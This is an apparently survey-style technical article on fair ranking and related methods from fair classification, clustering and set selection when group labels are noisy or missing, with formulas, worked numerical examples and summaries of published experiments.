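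In the recruiter's alternating list, he takes B's first place, and every actual member of B moves down two positions. The best of them falls from second to fourth, which cuts her exposure from 0.63 to 0.43, and the last one drops off the list. *Fair ranking* makes the related point that unequal uncertainty between groups has worse effects in rankings because rankings are comparative.

This dependence on the rest of the list also limits models that avoid labels by building fairness into the scores. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that scoring each item separately and then sorting cannot always reach the best trade-off between utility and fairness, even if the model has unlimited data and knows every item's group.

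For example, three equally relevant applicants, one from group A and two from group B, compete for three places with exposure weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If the applicant from A comes first, her exposure is 0.43 higher than B's average. If she comes last, it is 0.32 lower, and if she comes in the middle, it is only 0.12 lower. But a score that depends only on relevance and group gives both members of B the same value, so sorting puts her either above both of them or below both of them. If the next list has two applicants from A and one from B, the one from B should go in the middle, and no fixed pair of scores can produce both orders.

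Adding random noise to each score does not fix this, because two members of B with independent noise will sometimes both rank above her or both rank below her. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian prove the general result for random scores as well. In their experiments, the gap was much smaller when the designer put most of the weight on utility. They got closer to the ideal by re-ranking with beam search, which builds several partial lists in parallel and keeps the most promising ones.

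Re-ranking again requires group labels. LinkedIn's DetConstSort algorithm, which Ghosh and colleagues chose for their experiments, guarantees each group a minimum count in the top k for every k. It moves higher-scoring candidates up wherever the minimums allow, so it needs every candidate's group label. Some fair classifiers also need group labels at decision time, for example to apply a different threshold to each group. In ranking, though, using scores alone to avoid labels can rule out the best lists.

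### Fair on average or fair in each list

Researchers disagree about whether to require fairness in every list or only on average across many. Some favour averages partly because a single order may be unable to split exposure evenly, as in Singh and Joachims's example of three men and three women. Their paper randomises between orders, while other work, such as *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), balances exposure over a sequence of searches.

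Averaging across lists can also reduce the uncertainty about labels. Suppose a platform fills ten vacancies with entirely different applicants, each equally likely to belong to either group. In any one top 10, the chance that one group holds at least seven places is 34%. Across all ten lists, the chance that one group holds at least 70 of the 100 places is under 0.01%. But the chance that at least one of the ten recruiters sees a list with seven or more applicants from the same group is 98.5%.

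The benefit depends on new people appearing in each list. If the same ten people come up in a thousand searches, reordering them each time reveals nothing about their groups. If the software infers the wrong group from a person's surname, it will make the same error in every search.

A ranking plan can be fair on average and still produce extreme lists. Mehrotra and Vishnoi describe a plan in which the best woman and the best man each have a 50% chance of first place, the second-best woman and man each have a 50% chance of second place, and so on down the list. This gives equal representation on average, but a designer could carry it out by tossing a coin between an all-female list and an all-male one.

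The two standards measure even mild randomisation differently. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two equally relevant applicants gets a place with exposure 1 and which gets a place with exposure 0.63. Their average exposure is equal, but in every list one of them gets 0.37 more than the other. Singh and Joachims's criterion averages exposure across the lists before comparing the applicants, so it gives an unfairness of zero. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian compare the applicants within each list first, arguing that a single query produces a single ranking, so their measure gives 0.37.

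Balagopalan and colleagues still average over searches but object to comparing only the averages. Two equally relevant people can receive the same total attention even if one alternates between first and last place while the other is always in the middle. Attention can also be unwelcome if the search has negative connotations. They warn that a measure treating all attention as good can make a system look fairer than it is.

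In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021), whether to randomize the order depends on how often the ranking is repeated. An online shop shows the same products many times a day, and the stakes are low each time. If it tosses a coin between two equally good products for each search, both will soon have appeared first about equally often. A job is filled only once, so a coin toss gives two equally good applicants the same chance, but only one gets the job.

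A random procedure is also hard to check when there is only one search. An auditor can test a shop's randomization statistically over thousands of searches, but one hiring decision looks the same whether the employer tossed a coin or preferred the winner. Employers may be less willing to give up quality when hiring for only one job.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims nevertheless defend randomisation in one-off decisions. They argue that an employer who always prefers a grade average of 3.91 to one of 3.90 is also breaking a tie more or less at random, but with a rule that is easier to defend. A coin toss gives both applicants a chance. This is a good argument for choosing randomly between two nearly identical applicants, but a much weaker one for a procedure that might give a recruiter an all-male list.

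*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* combines the two approaches by randomising only among lists that meet the group limits. It sets out several axioms for a fair random ranking and proves that exactly one probability distribution over such lists satisfies them. An applicant then has a chance at a higher place, and a recruiter who sees only one list still gets the required mix of groups.

However, the limits apply to recorded groups. If the labels are unreliable, every list the method draws can meet the limits for recorded members of B but contain the wrong number of actual members. Randomising the order cannot fix this, nor can it overcome the impossibility that Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove.

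For a recruiter with one vacancy, limits on each list are the better standard, because no other searches can offset a bad list. These limits also make uncertainty about labels most visible. If the labels are uninformative, the recruiter can be 95% sure only that neither group has more than 60 of the 100 places, and cannot promise any mix in the top 2. A platform that fills thousands of vacancies can promise much more about its lists taken together, provided that different people appear in them and their label errors are not all in the same direction.

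## Methods from fair classification and whether they carry over to ranking

Since 2018, researchers have found several ways to train or correct a fair classifier when group labels are wrong or missing. Their theorems concern yes-or-no decisions. Mehrotra and Celis wrote in 2021 that it was not clear how to extend three of these methods even to choosing an unordered set. The conclusions about ranking below are therefore inferences from each method's assumptions, not published results.

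### Tightening the tolerance

Suppose an employer will accept a small gap between the pass rates of two groups, A and B, but has only unreliable group labels. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) describe the errors with two contamination rates. A share $a$ of the people labeled B really belong to A, and a share $b$ of the people labeled A really belong to B.

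Say the software passes 50% of A and 30% of B, and both contamination rates are 0.15. The people recorded as A then pass at a rate of 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 30 = 47%, and the people recorded as B pass at 33%. The true gap is 20 points, but the recorded gap is only 14. In general,

$$\text{recorded gap}=(1-a-b)\times\text{true gap}.$$

An employer who wants a true gap of at most 0.20 should therefore train the classifier to a recorded gap of at most 0.14, using any fair training method with an adjustable tolerance. The same identity holds for equal opportunity if the employer measures the contamination rates among qualified people only.

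Contamination rates differ from flip rates when the groups differ in size. If every label flips with probability 0.15 and B is 20% of the pool, 41% of the people recorded as B belong to A, while only 4% of the people recorded as A belong to B. The recorded gap is then 54% of the true one, so a tolerance of 0.20 on the true gap becomes 0.11 on the recorded gap.

Lamy and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,918 American offenders that researchers use to predict reoffending. They flipped each race label with probability 0.15. With the tightened tolerance, the classifier came close to the intended gap and lost a little accuracy compared with training on clean labels. Without the tightening, it far exceeded the intended gap. Guessing the true labels and then training on the guesses lost much more accuracy. On law school data, the method also worked when the estimate of the error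 rate was somewhat inaccurate.

The identity needs two conditions. Within each group, errors in the recorded label must be unrelated to anything else about a person, and the decision must not depend on that label. Lamy and colleagues meet the second condition by barring the classifier from using the label when it decides, which they call a common legal restriction.

A re-ranker cannot meet this condition because it moves people according to their labels. In the earlier list that alternates between recorded groups after 10% of the labels have flipped, the recorded gap in the top 36 is zero. The identity implies that the true gap is also zero, yet only about 9 of the 36 belong to B. Tightening the tolerance to 80% of its original value does not help, because the recorded gap is already zero.

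The identity still holds if the software sorts by a score that ignores the labels. The gap between the recorded groups' chances of reaching the top 100 is then, on average over the label errors, $(1-a-b)$ times the true gap.

### Correcting the counts

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, work directly with flip rates and allow more than two groups. They write $H_{ij}$ for the probability that a member of group $i$ is recorded as $j$, and assume that these rates are known and that each group's labels are right more than half the time. If $u$ lists the number of people who pass from each true group, the expected numbers for the recorded groups are $\hat u=H^{\top}u$. Inverting the matrix gives an estimate of the true numbers, $u\approx(H^{\top})^{-1}\hat u$, and they put these estimates into the fairness constraint during training. For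 two groups, the estimate for B is

$$u_B\approx\frac{(1-h_A)\,\hat u_B-h_A\,\hat u_A}{1-h_A-h_B},$$

where $h_A$ is the chance that a member of A is recorded as B, and $h_B$ is the reverse.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the software passes 200 from A and 100 from B. Let $h_A$ be 0.1 and $h_B$ be 0.3. On average, 210 of the people who pass will have an A label and 90 a B label. The recorded groups will have 600 members in A and 400 in B, so their pass rates will be 35% and 22.5%, and the ratio of B's rate to A's will be 0.64. The formula recovers the true pass counts of 200 and 100, and with them the true ratio of 0.50.

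Celis, Huang and colleagues used the same two flip rates in experiments on Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. These are their results with sex as the protected attribute:

| Training method | Accuracy | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80% | 0.31 |
| Constraint on the noisy labels | 76% | 0.68 |
| Tightened tolerance, medium setting | 67% | 0.85 |
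| Corrected constraint, target ratio 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

They say they measured these ratios on a noisy version of the test data. Random errors make groups look more alike, so the true ratios may have been lower.

Their theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the trained classifier fits the data at least as well as the best fair one and misses the target ratio by at most $3\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. The amount of data required depends on the noise, the complexity of the classifier and $\lambda$, a lower bound on the share of the whole pool that both belongs to a given group and passes. With $\lambda=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and the flip rates above, the guarantee requires tens of billions of records. The experiments needed fewer than 50,000, so the constants are very pessimistic, but the guarantee still applies only to large populations.

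The correction can give impossible answers at the top of a ranking. Suppose the software sorts applicants without using their labels, and the flip rates are again 0.1 and 0.3. If nobody in the top 10 has a B label, the formula estimates that the list includes −1.7 members of B. If all ten have B labels, it estimates 15. These estimates are right on average over many lists, but a recruiter cannot use them to enforce a limit of five in a particular top 10.

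If the software also chooses people by their labels, the correction fails at every length. For the alternating list with 10% flips, the correction estimates 18 members of B in the top 36, twice the actual number. The matrix $H$ gives the chance that a member of A will be recorded as B, whereas a re-ranker needs the chance that a person with a given score who is recorded as B belongs to B.

### Adjusting decisions after training

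In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed a method that changes a classifier's decisions without changing the classifier. It outputs yes with a probability that depends on the classifier's yes or no and the person's group. With two groups there are four such probabilities, and the designer chooses the ones that satisfy equalized odds with the fewest errors.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked what happens if the labels are wrong when the designer chooses the four probabilities but right when the software applies them. They define the bias for an outcome $y$, such as being qualified, as

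$$\text{Bias}_y=\big|P(\text{yes}\mid y,A)-P(\text{yes}\mid y,B)\big|.$$

They prove that the adjustment never increases this bias if two conditions hold. Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the classifier's prediction. For each outcome, the two groups' error rates must also add up to at most 1, with neither rate equal to 1. In a pool split evenly by group and outcome, the adjustment therefore reduces the bias of a biased classifier at any random flip rate below 50%. Random errors make the classifier look fairer than it is, so the method corrects in the right direction but too little. At a flip rate of 50%, it usually makes no correction.

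The first condition matters a great deal. When Awasthi and colleagues flipped labels only for misclassified people in the Adult data, the bias rose sharply even at moderate error rates.

They also tested the adjustment with realistic errors, using 1,885 survey records about drug use. They predicted each person's gender from two personality scores and got 40% wrong. For amphetamines, the adjustment reduced the bias from 0.085 to 0.076 among users and from 0.106 to 0.065 among non-users. For cannabis, the bias among non-users rose from 0.052 to 0.073. They attribute this increase to the small sample.

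This method seems the closest to fair ranking because, like a re-ranker, it adjusts the output of a finished model. But Awasthi and colleagues assume that group labels are correct at decision time, and suggest that an employer can usually check them. An employer who can do so could give the correct labels to an ordinary re-ranker. The theorem does not cover label errors at the step where a search engine uses guessed labels to rank results.

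Errors in group labels at decision time do limited damage in classification. Suppose the software passes 50% of the qualified members of A and 30% of the qualified members of B, and the employer closes the gap by also accepting 29% of the rejected people in B. If 15% of the group labels are wrong when the software applies this rule, B's rate rises to 47% instead of 50% and A's rises to 52%, so the gap still shrinks from 20 points to 5.

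A re-ranked list gains much less, because the software gives the extra places to the highest scorers with a B label, and wrong labels are most common among them. Awasthi and colleagues left errors at decision time for future work.

### Preparing for the worst labels

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, first calculated how much harm trusting the recorded group labels can do. Suppose a classifier satisfies a fairness constraint for a recorded group that is the same size as the true group. If at most a share $\gamma$ of the true group's members are mislabeled, the classifier violates the constraint for the true group by at most $\gamma$. If 10% of them are mislabeled, the true group's pass rate could differ from the overall rate by up to 10 percentage points, even though the recorded group's rate matches it.

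Their remedy is to require fairness for every population that the true group might be:

$$\min_\theta\; \text{loss}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\tilde p:\,TV(\tilde p,\hat p_j)\le\gamma_j} \text{violation}_j(\theta,\tilde p)\le 0\quad\text{for each group } j.$$

Here $\hat p_j$ is the distribution of people recorded as group $j$, and $TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This is distributionally robust optimization, which means training against the worst distribution within a fixed distance.

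They also give a less pessimistic version, which uses a small sample of people with both true and recorded labels. Suppose 100 people are recorded as B, the sample suggests that 85 of them belong to B, and 40 of the 100 pass. If all 15 mislabeled people passed, only 25 of the 85 members of B did, or 29%. If none of the 15 passed, the rate is 40 out of 85, or 47%. The classifier has to satisfy the constraint for every rate in this range.

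In tests on the Adult data and on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, Wang, Guo and colleagues gave 10% to 50% of the people the wrong group label. Both methods met the constraints on average at every noise level, whereas a classifier that treated the labels as correct violated them more and more as the noise grew. Both methods lost accuracy, especially the distributionally robust one.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, consider an adversary who sees all the training data and can then change the group labels of a share $\eta$ of the people, choosing which ones. They measure fairness by the ratio of the lowest group pass rate to the highest. An adversary can easily distort the pass rate of a group with few members who pass, so they accept only classifiers that pass enough people from every recorded group. They use $\lambda$ for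 a lower bound on the number of people that the best fair classifier passes from any one group, as a share of the whole pool.

With enough data, the trained classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by little more than $2\eta$. Its fairness ratio falls short of the target $\tau$ by little more than

$$\frac{8\eta\tau}{\lambda-2\eta}.$$

They also prove that no method can improve the fairness guarantee by more than a constant factor without losing a great deal of accuracy, and that without a lower bound on $\lambda$ no useful guarantee is possible, even for tiny $\eta$. In their synthetic test, the method of Celis, Huang and colleagues, which is designed for random errors, was significantly less accurate than theirs at the same level of fairness.

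The formula can be applied to a ranking by treating a place in the top $k$ as a positive decision. It gives a useful guarantee only if the shortfall is smaller than the target, which requires $\eta < \lambda/10$.

| Decision in a pool of 1,000 | Fewest passes in any group | Wrong labels the guarantee can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass half of each group | 250 | fewer than 25 |
| List of 100, split evenly | 50 | fewer than 5 |
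| Top 10, split evenly | 5 | none |

The theorem is about large random samples, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem. A direct count supports the same conclusion. If 75 of the 500 B labels in the recruiter's pool are wrong and nobody knows which, a classifier that passes 200 people with B labels has passed at least 125 members of B. The recruiter's list has only 50 people with B labels, and all 50 labels could be wrong.

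### Training without labels

The label-free approach starts with work that Hashimoto and colleagues published in 2018. They worried about a feedback loop in which a model serves one group badly, the group's members leave, and the next model has even less data about them. Their method trains on the worst reweighting of the data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q:\,\chi^2(q,p)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[\text{loss}(\theta)].$$

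Here $p$ is the distribution of the data, and $q$ is any distribution within a chi-squared distance $r$ of it. If $r$ is large enough, one such $q$ is the distribution of group B alone. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore limits B's average loss without using group labels. In practice, the method gives more weight to people for whom the model makes large errors.

Lahoti and colleagues refined this in 2020 with adversarially reweighted learning, in which a second network learns which kinds of people the model gets wrong and increases their weight. Wang, Yin and colleagues point out in their survey that the worst-served people may be outliers or hard cases rather than members of a disadvantaged community.

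Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, propose an algorithm that learns its own division of people into groups, which need not correspond to sex or race, and a separate classifier for each group. The goal is for each group's classifier to be at least as accurate for that group's members as a shared classifier or any other group's classifier. They report that the algorithm can outperform baselines that are given people's protected attributes.

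These methods address a model's accuracy, so they may not satisfy the recruiter's limits on places in the ranking. Suppose a scoring model learns from managers' past ratings, and the managers rated members of A more highly. A model that predicts every rating perfectly has no loss on anyone, so reweighting changes nothing, and the top 10 may still consist entirely of A. Label-free training could help a ranking if the problem is less accurate scores for B.

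Using the separate classifiers of Cai and colleagues for ranking raises a further problem, because everything in a list must be scored on the same scale. A score of 0.8 from one classifier has to mean the same as 0.8 from another, and high accuracy within each group does not ensure that.

### Fourteen classifiers compared

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared many of these methods directly in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*. They tested two ordinary classifiers, seven fair classifiers that trust the group labels, three that tolerate noise in those labels, and two that don't use them. Of the noise-tolerant methods, two were by Wang, Guo and colleagues, and one was by Mozannar and colleagues for labels scrambled for privacy. The two that don't use group labels were one by Hashimoto and one by Lahoti.

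Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson used four tasks, which were to predict public health insurance coverage and employment from Californian census data, admission to law school, and whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. They flipped the recorded sex with probabilities from 10% to 90%, repeated each test ten times, and measured fairness using the true labels.

Four classifiers did consistently well, and two of them treated the group labels as correct. One reweights the training data to balance groups and outcomes, and the other turns the fairness constraint into a series of ordinary classification problems. The remaining two were Mozannar's method and Lahoti's. Lahoti's was nearly as fair as the label-based methods on three tasks but did not equalize the odds on the employment task. Both methods of Wang, Guo and colleagues were inaccurate on all four tasks, and Hashimoto's was inaccurate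 on two. The comparison left out the method of Celis, Huang and colleagues because its code did not support the fairness measure.

The good results under noise call for caution. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information, so a classifier that is as fair there as at 10% must be fair for some other reason. On the law school and diabetes data, even the ordinary classifiers came close to equalized odds before any noise was added, so there was little unfairness to remove. The fairness measure also averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so a classifier with gaps of +10 and −10 points is scored as perfectly fair.

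The results most relevant to ranking come from the two methods that, like a re-ranker, use each person's group label to adjust decisions after training. Without any label noise, they were the two least fair classifiers in the study. One, which swaps outcomes for people near the decision boundary, stayed unfair on every dataset at every noise level. The other's fairness varied with the noise level on three of the four datasets. Noise was therefore not their only problem, but neither result is encouraging for re-ranking with inaccurate labels.

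### Where a learned scoring function can use these methods

Most fair classification methods that still work with noisy group labels need those labels only in training, and their guarantees are for population averages. They are therefore best suited to learning to rank, which can also use group labels only in training.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, make the connection explicit. They treat each pair of a query and an item as a yes-or-no decision about whether to return that item for that query. Definitions such as demographic parity and equal opportunity then apply directly, and they add the violation as a penalty in training. For demographic parity, the penalty uses

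$$\Gamma=\Big|\frac{1}{|S_A|}\sum_{(q,d)\in S_A}s(q,d)-\frac{1}{|S_B|}\sum_{(q,d)\in S_B}s(q,d)\Big|,$$

where $s(q,d)$ is the model's probability of returning item $d$ for query $q$, and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the training pairs whose items belong to A and B.

Because this is a gap between two group averages and the scoring function does not use the group label, the identity of Lamy and colleagues should carry over unchanged. If both contamination rates are 0.15, the designer would train until the recorded gap was 70% of the gap they would accept.

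In ranking, the same person appears in many searches. A million training pairs drawn from 2,000 people include only 2,000 group labels, so label errors average out much more slowly than the size of the dataset suggests. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that fairness in training carries over to future searches, and their proof allows for dependence between items in the same search. Label errors that recur across searches are another source of dependence. Konstantinov and Lampert's definition of fairness covers only which items the system returns, not their order.

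Pairwise fairness takes account of order. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) looks at pairs of items in which one should rank above the other, and measures how often the model orders them correctly. Its cross-group criterion requires this accuracy to be the same whether the better item comes from group A and the worse one from group B, or the other way round.

Label errors turn out to be harmless to this criterion in the same way. Suppose that the contamination rates are $a$ and $b$ among both the better and the worse items, and that the errors are independent. The pairs with a better item recorded as B and a worse one recorded as A are a mixture. A share $(1-a)(1-b)$ of them are what they seem, a share $ab$ are the exact reverse, and in the rest both items come from the same group. Pairs recorded the other way round include the same shares of same-group pairs, so these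 cancel when the designer subtracts one accuracy from the other. The recorded gap is the true gap times

$$(1-a)(1-b)-ab=1-a-b,$$

which is 0.7 again if both rates are 0.15.

The cancellation fails if the mix of groups differs between the better and worse items, as in the recruiter's pool. The designer would then have to estimate separate rates for the better and worse items and correct for both.

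Exposure constraints are another candidate. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) trains a neural ranker under a limit on the gap in average exposure between two groups, allowing a gap of at most 0.015 in the test. The experiment treats group membership as known. If 15% of each recorded group actually belonged to the other group, the limit on the gap between recorded groups would have to be 0.0105 to match a limit of 0.015 between the true groups.

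That works only if training averages the gap over many lists before taking its size. Suppose training instead squares the gap in each list, and the group labels are pure noise. In a list of ten with five labels of each kind and logarithmic weights, the recorded groups will typically differ in average exposure by about 0.14, in either direction. Squaring stops these differences from canceling across lists, so the model is penalized for gaps that have nothing to do with the real groups, and rescaling the tolerance cannot remove these gaps.

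Even with perfect labels, a fairness penalty in training does not make each ranking fair. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021) points out that models trained this way can produce individual rankings that are far from fair, and that the designer cannot set the size of the violation in advance. It proposes putting an optimization step inside the model to enforce the fairness constraints on every predicted ranking. *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (2021) likewise applies its fairness penalty both in training and when ranking new items. Both methods need a group label for every new item, so they lose the advantage of needing labels only in training, which made training the best place to deal with noisy labels.

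## Methods from fair clustering and fair set selection

Fair clustering divides a pool into clusters of similar items, and fair set selection chooses a fixed number of items without ordering them. Both resemble re-ranking more closely than classification does, because their algorithms need group information about the people they assign or choose. Methods that use group probabilities existed for clustering by 2020 and for selection by 2021.

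### Expected counts in a cluster

A clustering algorithm typically picks a fixed number of centers and assigns every person to one of them. The k-center version minimizes the greatest distance between any person and their center. Fair clustering also limits each group's share of every cluster, for example to between 40% and 60%, so the algorithm may have to assign some people to a center other than their nearest.

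Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, replaced the unknown number of group members in a cluster with its expected value. If $p_v^h$ is the probability that person $v$ belongs to group $h$, every cluster $C$ must satisfy

$$l_h\,|C|\;\le\;\sum_{v\in C}p_v^h\;\le\;u_h\,|C|,$$

where $l_h$ and $u_h$ are the lowest and highest shares allowed. A cluster of five people with a 0.9 probability of belonging to B and five with a 0.1 probability has an expected count of five.

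Their algorithm first chooses the centers with an ordinary method that ignores groups. It then assigns people to centers with a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but the solution may assign half of a person to one cluster and half to another. A final rounding step turns these fractions into whole assignments.

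Suppose the linear program half-assigns six people to a cluster, and their probabilities of belonging to B are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The cluster then has a size of 3 and an expected 1.6 members of B. The algorithm sorts the people by probability, pairs them off, and assigns one person from each pair to the cluster. After rounding, the expected number of B members is between 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4 and 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8. Because the pairs cover separate ranges of probability, their rounding errors add up to at most the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, which is at most 1.

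With two groups, rounding therefore changes any cluster's expected count by at most one person. If the method for choosing centers gives an objective value at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, the fair clustering's objective value is at most $\alpha+2$ times the minimum among clusterings that meet the limits. A standard k-center method has $\alpha=2$, so the factor is 4.

With more than two groups, Esmaeili and colleagues draw a group for each person at random from the probabilities, then run an ordinary fair clustering algorithm with those groups. This works only if every cluster is large. They originally wrote that this method ran in polynomial time, but in a corrected version of the paper they say that the algorithm may have to try every combination of centers to keep or close, which is about a million combinations for 20 centers. In their experiment they kept all the centers.

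They tested the two-group method on 4,521 bank customers, with marital status as the group, after flipping each label with a probability of 20% or 30%. Clustering without regard to groups missed the limits on expected group counts by up to 25 people. Their method missed them by less than one person and raised the clustering cost by no more than 2%. Assigning everyone to their likelier group and then running a fair clustering algorithm also came close to the limits, but with a much higher clustering cost. This shortcut can also make the problem impossible to solve. For example, if everyone has a 51% chance of belonging to B, it puts everyone in B, and no cluster can be balanced.

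### A cap on the number of wrong labels

A limit on the expected count does not limit the actual count. Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*, give the example of 14 people who each have a 50% chance of belonging to either group. Any way of dividing them into clusters is fair in expectation, yet every cluster could contain only one group. If memberships are independent, a cluster of seven will contain only one group 1.6% of the time. But the method of Esmaeili and colleagues does not require independence in the two-group case, and the risk is much greater if memberships are correlated.

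Duppala and colleagues drop the individual probabilities. The designer instead states the largest number of people who could be wrongly recorded as members of each group, and the largest number who could be wrongly left out. The clustering must then be fair for every set of true labels consistent with these caps. There may be an enormous number of such sets, but the designer only has to check the worst case for each cluster:

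$$\frac{\text{recorded members of }h+m_h^+}{|C|}\le u_h,\qquad \frac{\text{recorded members of }h-m_h^-}{|C|}\ge l_h.$$

Here $m_h^+$ is the cap on members of $h$ who are missing from the record, and $m_h^-$ is the cap on people wrongly recorded as $h$.

If both caps are 10, a cluster with 50 recorded members of each group could actually contain 40 to 60 members of B, while one with 10 of each could contain 0 to 20. The algorithm therefore cannot guarantee fair proportions in small clusters, so it opens fewer, larger ones as the caps rise.

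For k-center, their algorithm's objective value is at most three times the minimum. Rounding may push a group's share past its limit by up to 2 divided by the sum of the $m_h^-$ caps. This bound shrinks as the caps rise because the clusters must then be larger.

Duppala and colleagues tested their method on three datasets with ten clusters, setting the caps at between 1% and 10% of the pool. More than half of its violations were zero, and the rest were at most 0.1 percentage points. For a fair clustering algorithm that trusted the labels, the worst case within the caps was a cluster with no members of one group. The method of Esmaeili and colleagues did nearly as badly. However, Duppala and colleagues tested it by flipping the labels of all the members of a group in a cluster together, so the result is little evidence of how it handles independent errors. Their own method also had higher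 clustering costs than both others.

Other work on unreliable labels in clustering is about deliberate attacks. In 2023, Chhabra and colleagues showed that an adversary who changes some people's group labels can make fair clustering algorithms produce unfair results, and proposed a defense that combines many clusterings. *Reproducibility Study of "Robust Fair Clustering"* (Ponticelli and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiments with additional datasets and confirmed that both the attack and the defense work. Duppala and colleagues object that the defense has no theoretical guarantee and that the adversary is assumed to be able to change the labels of only a fixed subset of people.

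Few clustering papers so far address uncertain group labels. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) assumes that each object's group is known. So does *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026), which handles subgroups defined by several attributes at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 subgroups, many of them nearly empty, and a few wrong labels would matter most in those.

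### Selecting a set from group probabilities

Mehrotra and Celis start from the problem that a designer would solve if the true groups were known, which they call the target problem. There are $m$ applicants with scores $w_i$, and the employer wants to choose $n$ of them with the highest total score. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the employer chooses applicant $i$ and 0 otherwise. The target problem is

$$\max_x\sum_i w_ix_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_\ell\le\sum_{i\in G_\ell}x_i\le U_\ell\ \text{ for every group }\ell,\qquad \sum_i x_i=n,$$

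where $L_\ell$ and $U_\ell$ are the fewest and most members of group $\ell$ allowed.

The employer cannot check these limits without knowing who belongs to $G_\ell$. Mehrotra and Celis therefore write a "denoised" problem, in which the limits apply to the sum of the group probabilities $q_{i\ell}$, with some slack:

$$L_\ell-\delta n\;\le\;\sum_i q_{i\ell}x_i\;\le\;U_\ell+\delta n.$$

The slack $\delta n$ matters because a selection with an acceptable true count may have an expected count slightly outside the limits. If memberships are independent and the selection is fixed beforehand, the true and expected counts for every group differ by at most $\delta n$ with probability at least $1-2pe^{-\delta^2n/3}$, where $p$ is the number of groups.

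The denoised problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With two groups, even deciding whether any selection meets the limits is NP-hard. For example, if the limits require the expected number of members of A to be exactly 1, the employer must find applicants whose probabilities of belonging to A add up to exactly 1. This is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

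Mehrotra and Celis avoid this difficulty by letting $x_i$ be a fraction, which gives a linear program, and then rounding every fraction up to 1. Few values need rounding, because the program has a best solution with very few fractions. A linear program with $m$ variables has a best solution at a corner of the feasible region, where at least $m$ independent constraints hold exactly. Apart from the rules that each $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the only constraints are the $p$ group limits and the rule on total size. Each person's group probabilities add up to 1, so if all $p$ group limits hold exactly, the rule on total size is redundant. These constraints therefore supply at most $p$ of the $m$ needed, so at most $p$ of the $x_i$ are fractions and the rest are exactly 0 or 1.

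With two groups, for example, the solution might include 99 whole applicants, 0.4 of another and 0.6 of one more. Rounding both fractions up gives 101 applicants instead of 100.

### The guarantee and its limits

Their main theorem, Theorem 3.1, puts these steps together. With probability at least

$$1-4p\,e^{-\delta^2n/3},$$

the selection scores at least as highly as the best solution to the target problem, includes at most $p$ people too many, and breaks each group limit by at most $p+2\delta n$ people.

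| Number chosen | Slack $\delta$ | Bound on the chance of failure | Possible overshoot of a group limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.19% | 1,002 |
| 100 | 0.05 | over 100% | no guarantee |
| 100 | 0.39 | 5% | 80 |

With two groups, 10,000 people and a limit of 5,000 per group, the guarantee allows as many as 6,002 people from one group. Half of the extra thousand is slack that the designer added, and nearly all the rest allows for chance, although chance alone would very rarely move the count by more than 150. With 100 people and a limit of 50, the guarantee is meaningless because the overshoot of 80 would allow a list made up entirely of one group. The direct calculation for uninformative labels gave a much tighter bound, with a 95% chance that neither group would have more than 60 places.

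The theorem as stated is also too strong. Its proof applies the bound on the difference between true and expected counts to the best solution of the target problem. But that solution depends on the true groups, and the bound holds only for selections made without knowing them. Suppose 100,000 applicants each have a 50% chance of belonging to A, and the employer must choose 10,000 of them, with at most 1,000 from A. Someone who knew the true groups could easily do this, but anyone else would choose about 5,000 members of A, far more than the 2,002 that the theorem allows.

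The proof does work if the algorithm's selection is compared with selections that are made without knowing the true groups and have a reasonable chance of meeting the limits. The algorithm's selection then scores at least as well as any of those. The bound on the overshoot holds whenever the linear program has a solution. The later ranking theorem by Mehrotra and Vishnoi uses this kind of comparison.

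### Experiments on selection

Mehrotra and Celis compared their method with two approaches that assign everyone to their most likely group. One enforces limits on how many people are chosen from each assigned group, and the other penalizes imbalance. They chose 100 people in each main test and scored fairness from 0 to 1. When the target is equal representation, the score is 1 minus the difference between the largest and smallest group shares of the selection, so 0.9 means a gap of 10 people.

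| Test | No fairness limits | Limits on likeliest groups | Limits on group probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates differ by group | 0.81 | below 0.70 | above 0.92 |
| Lower scores for Black candidates, random labels | 0.74 | 0.82 to 0.87 | above 0.94 |
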